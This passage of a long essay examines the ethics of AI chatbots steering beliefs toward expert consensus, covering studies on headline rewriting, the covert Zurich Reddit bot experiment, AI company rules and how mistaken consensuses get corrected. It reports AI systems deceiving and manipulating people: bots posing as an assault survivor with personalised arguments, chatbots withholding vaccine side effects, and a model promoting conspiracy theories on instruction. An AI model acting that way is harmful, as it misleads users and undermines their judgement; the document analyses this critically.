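Suppose a health department wants search engines and chatbots to steer parents away from vaccine myths without disclosing this to the parents. To meet Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition, the department would have to measure whether parents' beliefs became more accurate, not just whether parents agreed more with the department. A parent who becomes certain that a vaccine has no side effects may agree with the department more while having less accurate beliefs. The department would also have to test related beliefs, such as what reactions to expect, and test them again months later.

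The condition requires that everyone is highly likely to benefit, which is easier to show for a broad system than for one that promotes a single claim. Suppose the experts are right about 90% of claims. Persuading a parent of one claim she rejects then has a 10% chance of replacing a true belief with a false one. If she adopts the experts' view on ten claims she rejects, she ends up with more true beliefs unless the experts are wrong about at least five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of that is about 0.2%.

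But this counts every belief equally, even though some mistakes do far more harm than others. Results can also be good on average while one group is worse off, such as the women in their fifties who went without treatment for severe hot flashes because the hormone warnings frightened them.

The department would then have to compare its system with the alternatives, including a good leaflet and a chatbot that only answers questions. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since the persuasive HPV chatbot did no better than official written material.

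The alignment condition would be harder to meet. Preventing disease is a reason for the system, but its secrecy and the parents' claim to decide for themselves are reasons against it, and even one such reason is enough to fail the condition. The power the system would give later governments is another reason against it. If the United States had built a system like this in 2024, for example, control of it could have passed to Robert F. Kennedy Jr. the following year.

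A more modest use of AI might meet both conditions. A clinic could have its chatbot give the overall rate of a side effect before any individual stories about it, because vivid stories can make rare events seem common. The chatbot has to present either the rate or the stories first anyway. The clinic could tell parents why it chose that order, let them read the stories first, and test in a randomised trial whether the order helped them estimate the risk more accurately. Parents who knew about the choice and could reverse it would have little reason to complain of interference.

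## Autonomy: informing, persuading and manipulating

Two mothers could be equally sure that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism, one because she read about the studies and the other because a chatbot made her ashamed of asking. Both hold the same accurate belief, so if the chatbot wronged the second mother, it was by the way it persuaded her. Philosophers would say that it failed to respect her epistemic autonomy, her ability and freedom to form beliefs by her own judgement.

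### Depending on experts

Strict epistemic autonomy would rule out taking anyone's word for anything. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén describes an Enlightenment ideal on which people who can evaluate the evidence themselves shouldn't rely on what others say. He thinks the ideal suits experts, which makes sense because agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they haven't copied one another. But few parents can evaluate a vaccine trial, and those who try without training may well do worse than if they had asked a doctor.

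Brown (2024) argues in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* that patients can depend on doctors and still be autonomous. Autonomy involves acting on one's own values, and false beliefs get in the way of that. A man who agrees to a vasectomy must know that it will make him infertile, but he needn't know how the body produces sperm, and he can learn what he needs to know from a doctor. Brown also draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who treats other people's word as a kind of evidence, which we can assess by asking whether the speaker is knowledgeable, careful and well-meaning.

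Philosophers disagree about how far we should defer to experts. Linda Zagzebski thinks that once we have good reason to regard someone as an authority, their belief should replace our own reasons on the subject. Jennifer Lackey objects that we would then have to accept even outrageous claims. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their word along with everything else we know. Lackey's view suits beliefs about risk better, because a mother may know something the general advice doesn't cover, such as how her son reacted to an earlier vaccine.

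People can rely heavily on experts and keep their epistemic autonomy, provided they can judge whom to rely on and change their minds about it. Brown warns that patients often can't do much except defer to their doctors, even where the doctors' expertise is limited. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) raises a similar concern about chatbots, since people who defer to them blindly may pick up hidden errors and biases. A chatbot is also harder to judge than a doctor, because it usually sounds just as fluent when it is wrong.

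### The same belief by different routes

Informing someone means giving her relevant information without trying to bring her to a particular conclusion. Rational persuasion aims at a conclusion but is open about that aim and relies on reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or exploits her judgement.

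Suppose the mother in Pennsylvania starts out unsure whether the measles vaccine causes autism and ends up 95% sure that it doesn't. The table lists five ways a chatbot might have led to this change. The middle column shows whether the method would have worked just as well if the vaccine did cause autism.

| What the chatbot does | Would it work for a false claim? | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
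| Answers her question by describing the Danish study of 650,000 children | No, because the study would have found a link | Informing |
| Says the clinic hopes to convince her, cites the same study and answers her objections | Much less well | Rational persuasion |
| Warns that other parents at the nursery will avoid her | Yes | Manipulation |
| Keeps telling her she is too anxious to think straight | Yes | Manipulation |
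| Tells her only true things, but deliberately leaves out that the vaccine can cause fever fits | Often | Disputed |

The question in the middle column is a useful test but not a complete definition. It resembles the philosopher Moti Gorin's proposal, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

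A more common test is whether the influence is hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This covers many cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that victims of nagging and guilt trips usually know what is happening. The warning about the other parents at the nursery isn't hidden either.

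Appeals to emotion are harder to classify. One strategy ChatGPT suggested to CHIBE's staff was to ask a relative to imagine how she would feel if her unvaccinated child fell seriously ill. This seems fair if the chatbot also gives the likelihood of serious illness, because her fear can then be in proportion to the danger. Without that number, she would be just as frightened whether the risk was one in a million or one in a hundred. A good purpose doesn't guarantee that an appeal is fair, since, as *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes, persuasion for people's own benefit can still use manipulative means.

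Framing a fact is also harder to judge than it looks. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate. A surgeon has to put it one way or the other, but according to the encyclopedia, that doesn't by itself justify picking the version that leads to the better choice. Its counterexample is a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people and uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The clinic that gives parents the rate of a side effect before the stories therefore needs a better defence than that something had to come first, such as that it is open about the order it chose.

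### Headlines for people who avoid climate news

Most experiments on climate beliefs make people read or hear the evidence, but outside experiments, sceptics can scroll past it. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics’ engagement with climate science*, tested whether an LLM could get sceptics to stop scrolling by rewriting headlines without changing the articles.

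The researchers started with 58 articles about climate science from mainstream news sites. For each article, they had Llama 3, an LLM made by Meta, write five headlines that were true to the article but didn't conflict with the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. The model then picked the headline least at odds with those beliefs and checked whether it was misleading. The researchers showed the chosen headlines to 302 people who didn't believe in climate change or weren't sure, and dropped 11 that failed to make the articles more appealing. A professional fact-checker rejected 19 of the remaining 47 as not accurate or representative enough, which left 28.

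The rewriting mostly took climate change out of the headlines. "Aircraft Turbulence is Worsening with Climate Change. Studying Birds Could Help" became "Birds May Hold the Key to Predicting Turbulent Skies". "Climate Science is Sound. Satellite Timelapse Doesn't Disprove Sea Level Rise" became "Experts Say Satellite Images Alone Can't Detect Sea Level Rise".

About 2,000 Americans then used an imitation social media feed with 11 climate headlines and nine about other science. Half saw the original climate headlines and half saw the rewritten ones. All participants voted each post up or down and bookmarked at least ten to read later. According to the study's methods, Bago and colleagues' instructions described the feed as a simulation with news articles as posts and didn't mention that an AI had rewritten any headlines.

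Sceptics upvoted 11 percentage points more of the climate posts when the headlines were rewritten. They also bookmarked 7 points more, but that increase was not statistically significant among sceptics alone. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, rewriting made more difference to sceptics than to believers on both measures. Believers responded about equally to both versions, so a news site could reach more sceptics without losing its usual readers.

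The effect on beliefs was much smaller. Everyone had to read one climate article they had bookmarked, then saw their earlier answers and could change them. Their answers moved an average of 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100 towards the scientific consensus, depending on the question. That average includes believers, who made up about 70% of the sample. The shift was no different for people who had seen the rewritten headlines, so any change came from reading the article. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have given the answer they thought was wanted.

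Rewritten headlines could therefore change beliefs only by getting more people to read. Suppose a sceptic's belief moves two points after she reads an article, and a new headline makes her seven percentage points more likely to read it. The headline then moves her belief by 0.14 points on average. These effects might add up over hundreds of headlines, or each might fade before the next headline arrives.

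Some sceptics seem to have felt misled. In two of four analyses, they felt more regret about bookmarking an article when its headline had been rewritten, perhaps because rewritten headlines led them to more alarming articles than they would otherwise have chosen. But they didn't trust the articles any less.

### Is accuracy enough?

The fact-checker made sure that the headlines were true, but people can mislead with the truth. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls one way of doing this "rational manipulation". The persuader sincerely believes her conclusion and argues for it with facts, but she withholds another fact that the listener might take as evidence against it, because she thinks it would lead him astray. The listener has no strong reason to expect this. A chatbot that hides the fever fits to protect a parent's confidence in the vaccine is doing exactly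 this.

Breakey thinks that this wrongs the listener even if he ends up with a true belief. The listener agreed to hear the speaker's reasons and assumed that she was being frank, but she decided that his reasoning couldn't be trusted and did part of it for him. His new belief is also fragile, because he has never heard the fact that might overturn it or the reply to that fact. Breakey allows that rare emergencies might justify such manipulation, but he doesn't think the general value of people believing the truth is enough to justify it.

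Not every omission is manipulative. Nobody has time to say everything, and Breakey accepts that persuaders can put their strongest points first. People also expect a salesperson or a lawyer to be one-sided. Doctors may urge a treatment, but they must also tell patients what they need to know to consent. A clinic's chatbot is closer to a doctor than to a salesperson, and a parent will probably assume that it is telling her everything important.

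By this standard the rewritten headlines are not rational manipulation, because the full evidence was in the article. They did leave out the article's subject, which a sceptic would have used to decide whether to read on. Breakey argues that choosing what to learn, and when, is part of running one's own life. But editors have always written headlines to draw in readers, and the originals were arguably written to draw in believers. It would not be unusual for a newspaper to run the headline about birds for everybody.

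The headline about satellites is more troubling. The article argued that satellite images don't disprove rising seas, but a sceptic who saw only "Experts Say Satellite Images Alone Can't Detect Sea Level Rise" might reasonably take it as support for his doubts. The headline could make beliefs less accurate among people who didn't click, and the experiment couldn't detect that.

Bago and colleagues suggest that news outlets could circulate several headlines at once, or that platforms could send the adapted ones to people they identify as likely sceptics. They acknowledge that people may see even well-meant efforts as manipulative. Targeting is more objectionable, because a sceptic wouldn't know that his neighbour had seen a franker headline. Breakey suggests asking whether a method would still work if the person knew about it. Readers probably wouldn't bookmark many articles in a feed that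 told them "We removed the words 'climate change' because we think you would have skipped this".

### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The Decoder reports that the bots posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that have changed their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. The figures include no human comments on the same posts, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive the bots were compared with people.

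Some of the comments relied on lies about who was speaking. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Notebookcheck adds that the researchers used each person's earlier posts to infer details such as age, ethnicity and politics, and gave these details to the bots replying to that person.

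The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI and that its moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The researchers replied that the benefits outweighed the risks, since society needs to know what persuasive AI can do. They also had people review each comment before posting it, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project. The moderators say that the committee approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers then switched to personalised ones without approval. 404 Media's follow-up, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, reports that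 the university said it was investigating and would not publish the results.

The people on the forum had consented to persuasion by asking for someone to change their minds, but they had not consented to this kind. Someone who says she has survived an assault is offering her experience as evidence, and the listener is right to give it weight. The bots had no experience to offer, so the evidence they gave was false. Their method also fails the test of truth-sensitivity, because it would work equally well for a false claim.

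If the bots had invented nothing and had only not said that they were AI, the harm would have been smaller, because an argument is equally sound whoever makes it. But people also notice how many others disagree with them, and dozens of accounts run by one research team would look like dozens of independent opinions. The study also wasn't the only way to learn about persuasion. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. The moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), contrasted this with experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it.

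### More facts than anyone can check

Even an openly identified chatbot that tells only the truth can make it hard for people to judge its claims for themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade best when they make many checkable claims. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 in a nine-minute conversation, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take an hour, so hardly anyone will do it.

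That doesn't make the conversation manipulative, because people constantly rely on things they haven't checked. But the listener may misjudge how much evidence she has. She feels she has heard 20 reasons, but most of her confidence rests on one, that the chatbot is reliable. There are enough true facts about any common vaccine to fill a nine-minute conversation for or against it, and if the chatbot chose its facts selectively, all 20 mislead her in the same direction.

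George Tsai's example of a father who overwhelms his daughter with reasons for studying law also applies here. A chatbot that respected a user's judgement would give its two or three strongest points, say how strong they are, mention the best opposing point and tell the user where to check these claims. It would stop there unless the user asked for more. Rational persuasion depends on evidence surviving the listener's scrutiny, so a chatbot has to give the user time to examine it.

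### Reporting the consensus without arguing for it

A chatbot might be able to move beliefs toward expert consensus without trying to persuade. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in Britain to rate how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

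Researching the topics made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and chatbots worked as well as search engines. People using chatbots were also slightly quicker, taking about 18 minutes for both topics compared with 20. In a second study of 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter people's existing views made no detectable difference compared with leaving its usual instructions in place. That is surprising given how much persuasive instructions matter elsewhere, and it may be because these people had specific facts to look up.

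The models date from 2024 and mostly couldn't search the web, so today's chatbots might compare better. The bigger limitation is that the researchers told people which topics to look into. A chatbot that only answers questions won't reach sceptics who don't ask, which is the problem Bago and colleagues wanted to solve. Informing people also isn't politically neutral, since looking into the topics moved people somewhat towards progressive opinions, whether they used a chatbot or a search engine.

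Reaching people who distrust experts may call for showing them more than one side. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two small studies, with 177 and 58 participants, of a chatbot called Infobot. It offered eight headlines about climate change, four from mainstream science and four opposing it, including some that called climate change a hoax. People who believed conspiracy theories trusted Infobot more than other people did and were more eager to use something like it again. In the first study, though, they spent less time on the mainstream summaries than on the opposing ones.

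Showing four headlines on each side suggests that scientists are evenly split, when almost all of them accept that humans are warming the planet. Shreya Dubey, who led the research, told Dolan that balance on a subject like this "is not a neutral act in itself". The studies measured trust and didn't show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Some of that trust probably came from flattering people's doubts.

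A chatbot can mention a minority view without giving it half the space. It could say that nearly all climate scientists blame human activity for global warming, explain the strongest objection and describe what researchers found when they investigated it. The objection based on the satellite record is a good example, since it was reasonable in the 1990s and the corrections to the data are easy to explain. Conspiracy believers might like this less than Infobot, but it would give them a more accurate idea of what scientists think.

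### The price of admitting doubt

Being honest about uncertainty also seems to reduce trust. In *Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction*, Chen, Zhang and Cao (2025) had 547 people in China discuss genetically modified technology with an LLM that expressed either a lot of uncertainty or a little. When it expressed a lot, people trusted it less and thought the technology was riskier and less beneficial, but they also wrote more and continued the conversation longer. Whether the LLM spoke as a scientist, a journalist or an ordinary internet user made no difference to trust.

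Longer conversations may mean people were thinking for themselves, or just that they hadn't got a clear answer. Either way, a calibrated chatbot should accept some loss of trust where the evidence is thin. But most scientists are confident that genetically modified food is safe, so expressing a lot of doubt about it would be misleading.

General warnings about AI don't solve the problem. In Zhou, Tu and colleagues' *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 500 people saw either the usual short disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of using LLMs for health information. The cards reduced trust by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations, and by more when they were specifically about health. But on average, people felt no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Those who already understood AI well did feel more confident, while those who understood it less only trusted it less.

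A parent needs to know which of a chatbot's answers to doubt. If everything it writes carries the same warning, she can't use that warning to distinguish a reliable answer about autism from an unreliable one about a new drug. She could if statements of uncertainty were attached to particular claims, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test those. They also measured how confident people felt rather than how well they chose.

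### Comparing AI with deliberation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a different way to tell good influence from bad. They compare how people's views change after talking to an AI with how they change in a deliberative poll, where randomly sampled citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and give their opinions again. The advantage is that people can accept a deliberative poll as a fair way to reach an answer even if they disagree about which answer is right.

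The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as energy, taxes, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six LLMs, a quarter of them about travel and the rest about the proposals. The LLMs had no instructions to persuade. On the whole, the proposals that gained support in the polls also gained support after conversations with the LLMs. This did not happen among the people who talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

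But opinions moved further apart after the conversations with LLMs, while the polls had brought them closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on an eleven-point scale in the polls, but it barely changed with the LLMs. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots are more likely than fellow citizens to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

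The benchmark from Hewitt and colleagues can't show that an AI respects people's judgement. A chatbot that knew a poll's results could frighten people into the same opinions and score perfectly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that different processes can produce similar results, and they advise against training models to match the polls. An AI also shouldn't have to match a poll when public deliberation has led to a factual mistake.

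Deliberation is a better standard for questions that experts can't settle, such as whether the gas depot's neighbours should have to accept the risk. If a chatbot made people more willing to accept the depot and careful discussion made them less willing, the company that ran the chatbot would need to explain the difference.

### What current rules permit

AI companies publish rules for how their models should influence people. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, in May 2024, said models should not try to change anyone's mind. If a user said the Earth was flat, the model was to state the facts and leave the user free to disagree. The 2025 versions instead forbid models from steering users to pursue the models' own agenda, and they count hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. By default, models should give views attention in proportion to their support, which rules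 out Infobot's even split of four against four.

The words "of their own" matter because when a clinic builds a chatbot to promote a vaccine, the agenda is the clinic's rather than the model's. The Model Spec lets businesses change many defaults, so it probably permits an openly persuasive HPV chatbot. It is stricter about politics, where models may write persuasive material for a broad audience but not material meant to manipulate particular people or groups.

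Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says more about methods. Claude may try to change beliefs by sharing evidence, giving arguments and appealing to emotions where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or create false impressions with technically true statements or selective emphasis. The constitution treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is similar to Breakey's question about whether a method still works once people know about it. The constitution would allow a clinic's chatbot to argue honestly for vaccination, but not to hide the fever fits so that a parent thinks there are none. Under either company's rules, a user can ask for a one-sided argument, so the mother could still ask a chatbot to try to talk her out of her fears.

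These documents describe what the companies want, but models don't always follow them. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually did.

The European Union's AI Act has legal force but covers much less. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A chatbot that shamed a mother into giving her son a safe vaccine would probably be legal under that article, because the vaccine would do him good. The rewritten headlines would probably be legal too. If the experts turned out to be wrong about the vaccine, the same technique might become illegal, even though the chatbot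 would have treated the mother the same way.

It would also be hard to apply Article 5 to the Zurich bots, since nobody has shown that they caused significant harm. Another part of the Act fits them better. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious.

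## How mistakes in a consensus get corrected, and what AI changes

An AI that obeys every rule against manipulation could still spread a mistake if the experts it relies on are wrong. The damage then depends on how soon people find and correct the mistake. Someone has to doubt the accepted view, and someone has to test it or try something different. Other people have to notice the result, and the bodies that write guidelines have to change their advice.

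The history of stomach ulcers shows how the correction of a consensus can stall. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and convinced most researchers that bacteria couldn't cause ulcers. He had used a stain that shows the species responsible poorly. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, doubted the usual explanation, excess acid, and began treating patients with antibiotics in 1958. By all reports the treatment worked, but he couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. His critics had reason to doubt him, since one doctor's reports looked weak beside Palmer's biopsies. The consensus changed only after Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, he and Barry Marshall published the finding in 1984, and other researchers repeated their work.

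### Mill on keeping doubt alive

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument for protecting people who doubt accepted beliefs. He wrote that even the most eminent people of every past generation had held many false opinions. Mill thought humanity does tolerably well only because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, and that experience isn't enough without discussion of what it means. He concluded that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

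Mill considered the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars based on judgements that may be wrong, so they may also suppress opinions they are sure are false. He replied that it is reasonable to act on an opinion that critics have had every chance to refute, which is quite different from assuming the opinion is true in order to stop them refuting it.

Mill's case against censorship applies to a search engine that hides a forum of worried parents, but not to a chatbot that argues for a vaccine, because the chatbot silences nobody. If chatbots convinced nearly everyone, though, people would still be free to challenge the consensus, but few would be left who wanted to. Mill thought that an open invitation to disprove a belief gives us the best assurance available, even if nobody accepts it. That seems too generous, because the lack of a rebuttal is good evidence for a belief only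 if somebody had the motive and the means to offer one.

Mill welcomed growing agreement on important truths, but he thought people understand a truth less well once nobody contests it, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for a real opponent. A chatbot could help, since it can state the best case against almost any view on request. It is less useful for finding new mistakes, because it draws mostly on objections people have already written down, while a patient who disagrees with her doctor may have had a reaction nobody has reported.

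### When sharing results does harm

A group can settle on the wrong answer even if everyone in it is honest and reasons well. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one that is better. Doctors already understand the old treatment, so using it reveals nothing about the new one. The researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

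Both get disappointing results. Such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. After all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four estimates are now below 50%, so nobody uses the new treatment again or learns that it was better. When the new treatment is better, two such results in a row happen 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been 56% and she would have tried again.

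Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, 10,000 times each. In some groups, every researcher saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring, and each saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups learned faster but settled on the worse treatment more often. In a ring, a run of bad luck misled only a few researchers at once, and the others carried on testing.

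In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that stubbornness gave similar protection, because researchers with strong initial opinions don't give up on a treatment after one bad result. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree. The best groups disagreed long enough to test both treatments properly before reaching agreement.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that this danger is limited to hard problems. Zollman had compared an option that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1%. Rosenstock and her co-authors gave ten researchers 1,000 trials each per round and raised the better option's success rate to make it easier to spot. The ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

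Large groups did well even on the original problem. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12% of simulations and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it in every simulation but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better safeguards than keeping researchers ignorant of one another's results. Some researchers could keep testing the less promising option, or everyone could require more data before dropping it.

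The researchers in these models share data, whereas a chatbot promoting a consensus mostly shares conclusions. Still, the models suggest which subjects need the most care. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer so much that quick agreement that it is dangerous does little harm. A drug with a small benefit or a rare side effect is more like Zollman's original problem, and people could easily stop studying it too soon.

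### Sheep farmers and AIDS patients

People outside research sometimes have evidence that the experts lack. In May 1986, rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident over the hills of Britain. The government first said there was no danger. In June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, and in July it made the ban indefinite. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that about 9,000 farms were affected. The last restrictions ended only in 2012.

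The scientists had expected the soil to bind the caesium, so that new grass would be clean. But according to the sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), they had based this on studies of alkaline clay. The hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile and gets back into the grass. Farmers who followed the advice to hold on to their lambs ran short of grazing, and some lost compensation because they hadn't sold in time.

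Wynne and his colleagues interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, who had warned scientists about an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. The scientists spread bentonite on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in to graze there. The farmers said that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, but later quietly abandoned the experiment because of the problem the farmers had described.

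But scientists, not the farmers, discovered the mistake about the soil, when they looked for the reason radiation levels in the sheep stayed high. So the case gives a good reason to listen to people about what they know first-hand, such as how sheep behave, but a weak reason to prefer their judgement to scientists' on the chemistry of caesium. Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, re-examined the case using a theory that distinguishes kinds of expertise. Under their theory, the public should sometimes be more involved in technical decisions and sometimes less.

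Suppose a chatbot in July 1986 had instructions to convince farmers that the caesium would soon be gone. It would have reported the government scientists' view accurately. A farmer who complained to it about the fences might have received a fluent explanation of soil chemistry, and the people running the experiment would never have heard from him.

American AIDS activists had more influence on the experts. The United States had no approved drug against the virus until 1987, and many patients put their hopes in trials of experimental ones. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) traces how activists won credibility with scientists and helped reform government-run trials. *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, a Times Higher Education review of Epstein's later book, describes an activist named Delaney, who years earlier had joined a drug trial that cured him but damaged the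 nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped the trial because of such side effects, but Delaney thought the cure was worth the damage. He wanted AIDS patients, rather than their doctors, to decide which risks to take.

That was partly a demand about values, on which doctors had no special authority. But patients also knew things researchers needed to know to design better trials, such as which rules patients would refuse to follow. Some patients in early trials pooled their pills so that nobody would get only a placebo, which blurred the comparison between the drug and the placebo.

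Both cases are famous because the lay people had a point. Parents who thought the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism also trusted their own observations over the experts, and large studies showed they were mistaken. Researchers were right to investigate the parents' claim, but they didn't need millions of other parents to believe it in order to do so.

### Which steps persuasion could weaken

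Researchers would probably keep questioning the consensus even if chatbots promoted it to the public, because they read the studies themselves and can build a reputation by overturning it. The trials that overturned the accepted view of hormone therapy went ahead even though many doctors and patients already believed in the drugs.

Testing depends more on the public, because people join a randomised trial only if they are unsure enough to let chance decide their treatment. If a chatbot had convinced nearly every woman over 50 in 1993 that hormones protect the heart, fewer might have accepted the risk of getting a placebo. A chatbot that told them no large trial had tested the claim would have given them a reason to take part.

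When a trial is impossible, researchers compare people who behave differently. The Danish study of the MMR vaccine, for example, needed some unvaccinated children for comparison. That is no reason to want children to go unvaccinated, and researchers can also compare countries with different vaccination schedules. But if AI made people's behaviour more uniform, there would be fewer such comparisons to make.

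AI persuasion could also stop patients from reporting drug reactions. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 50,000, two million people take it, and a tenth of those who have the reaction report it. Regulators can then expect four reports. If three are enough to start an investigation, the chance of an investigation is about 76%. Now suppose chatbots have convinced patients that the drug is safe, and half of those who would have reported the reaction blame something else. The expected number of reports falls to two, and the chance of an investigation to 32%.

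A chatbot could just as well increase reporting. If it recognised possible reactions and helped patients report them, it might double the expected number of reports to eight, and an investigation would be about 99% likely. The HPV vaccine trials measured parents' intentions, bookings and vaccinations, so they don't show which effect to expect.

Public pressure is harder to judge. Angry, well-organised patients got AIDS trials changed, and a chatbot that calmed them might have delayed the reform. But pressure can also come from people who falsely believe that vaccines cause autism, and an institution that changes its vaccine advice because of that belief isn't correcting a mistake.

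### When models learn from the people they persuade

Chatbots may also influence later chatbots. Developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and earlier models have influenced some of those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could entrench a false belief.

People count the same evidence twice when they treat an AI trained on their own views as an independent source. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that a pill protects the heart, and an AI trained on the views of people like her also puts the probability at 60%. If she treats its answer as independent evidence, her odds rise from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1, which makes her 69% sure. A new model is then trained on the views of people who are 69% sure, and confidence keeps rising although nobody has learned anything new about the pill.

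In the mathematical version, there is one AI and N − 1 users, each of whom keeps receiving fresh but imperfect evidence. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of a, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of b, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

(N − 1) × a × b > 1

Below that threshold, the evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 cross it. Qiu and colleagues note that this doesn't make lock-in inevitable among millions of users, because people tend to give each person less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion could also break the loop.

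They also used a small LLM to simulate 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics tested, the group converged on a position near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, since the simulated ones had instructions about how far to trust the authority and never saw outside evidence.

The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed conversations that more than 160,000 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, the decline was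 statistically significant on only two of six measures, and they don't know what caused the drops.

Less variety in beliefs isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people also agree more when they have all learned something true, such as that smoking causes cancer. To show that people are locked into a mistake, researchers would have to find that they kept believing it after good evidence against it had appeared.

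Some researchers fear a wider "knowledge collapse", in which AI gives people access to an ever narrower range of views. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) tested this by measuring how much LLMs' claims about the world vary, and found that the variety was generally increasing over time. Letting models look up documents also increased the variety. But on topics specific to one country, the models reflected knowledge in English more than in the local language, so they might miss a warning that doctors had published only in a local language.

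### The case for faster correction

The strongest reply to these worries is that a mistake often keeps harming people long after researchers have found it. For example, most of the boxed warnings on hormones stayed on the packets long after specialists found that the risks depended on age. A chatbot could have told each woman what the latest analysis meant for someone her age before a new textbook came out or her doctor heard of it.

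An agency can change its chatbot's answer for every user in a day, and experiments by Costello and colleagues on belief in conspiracy theories showed that people respond to corrections from AI.

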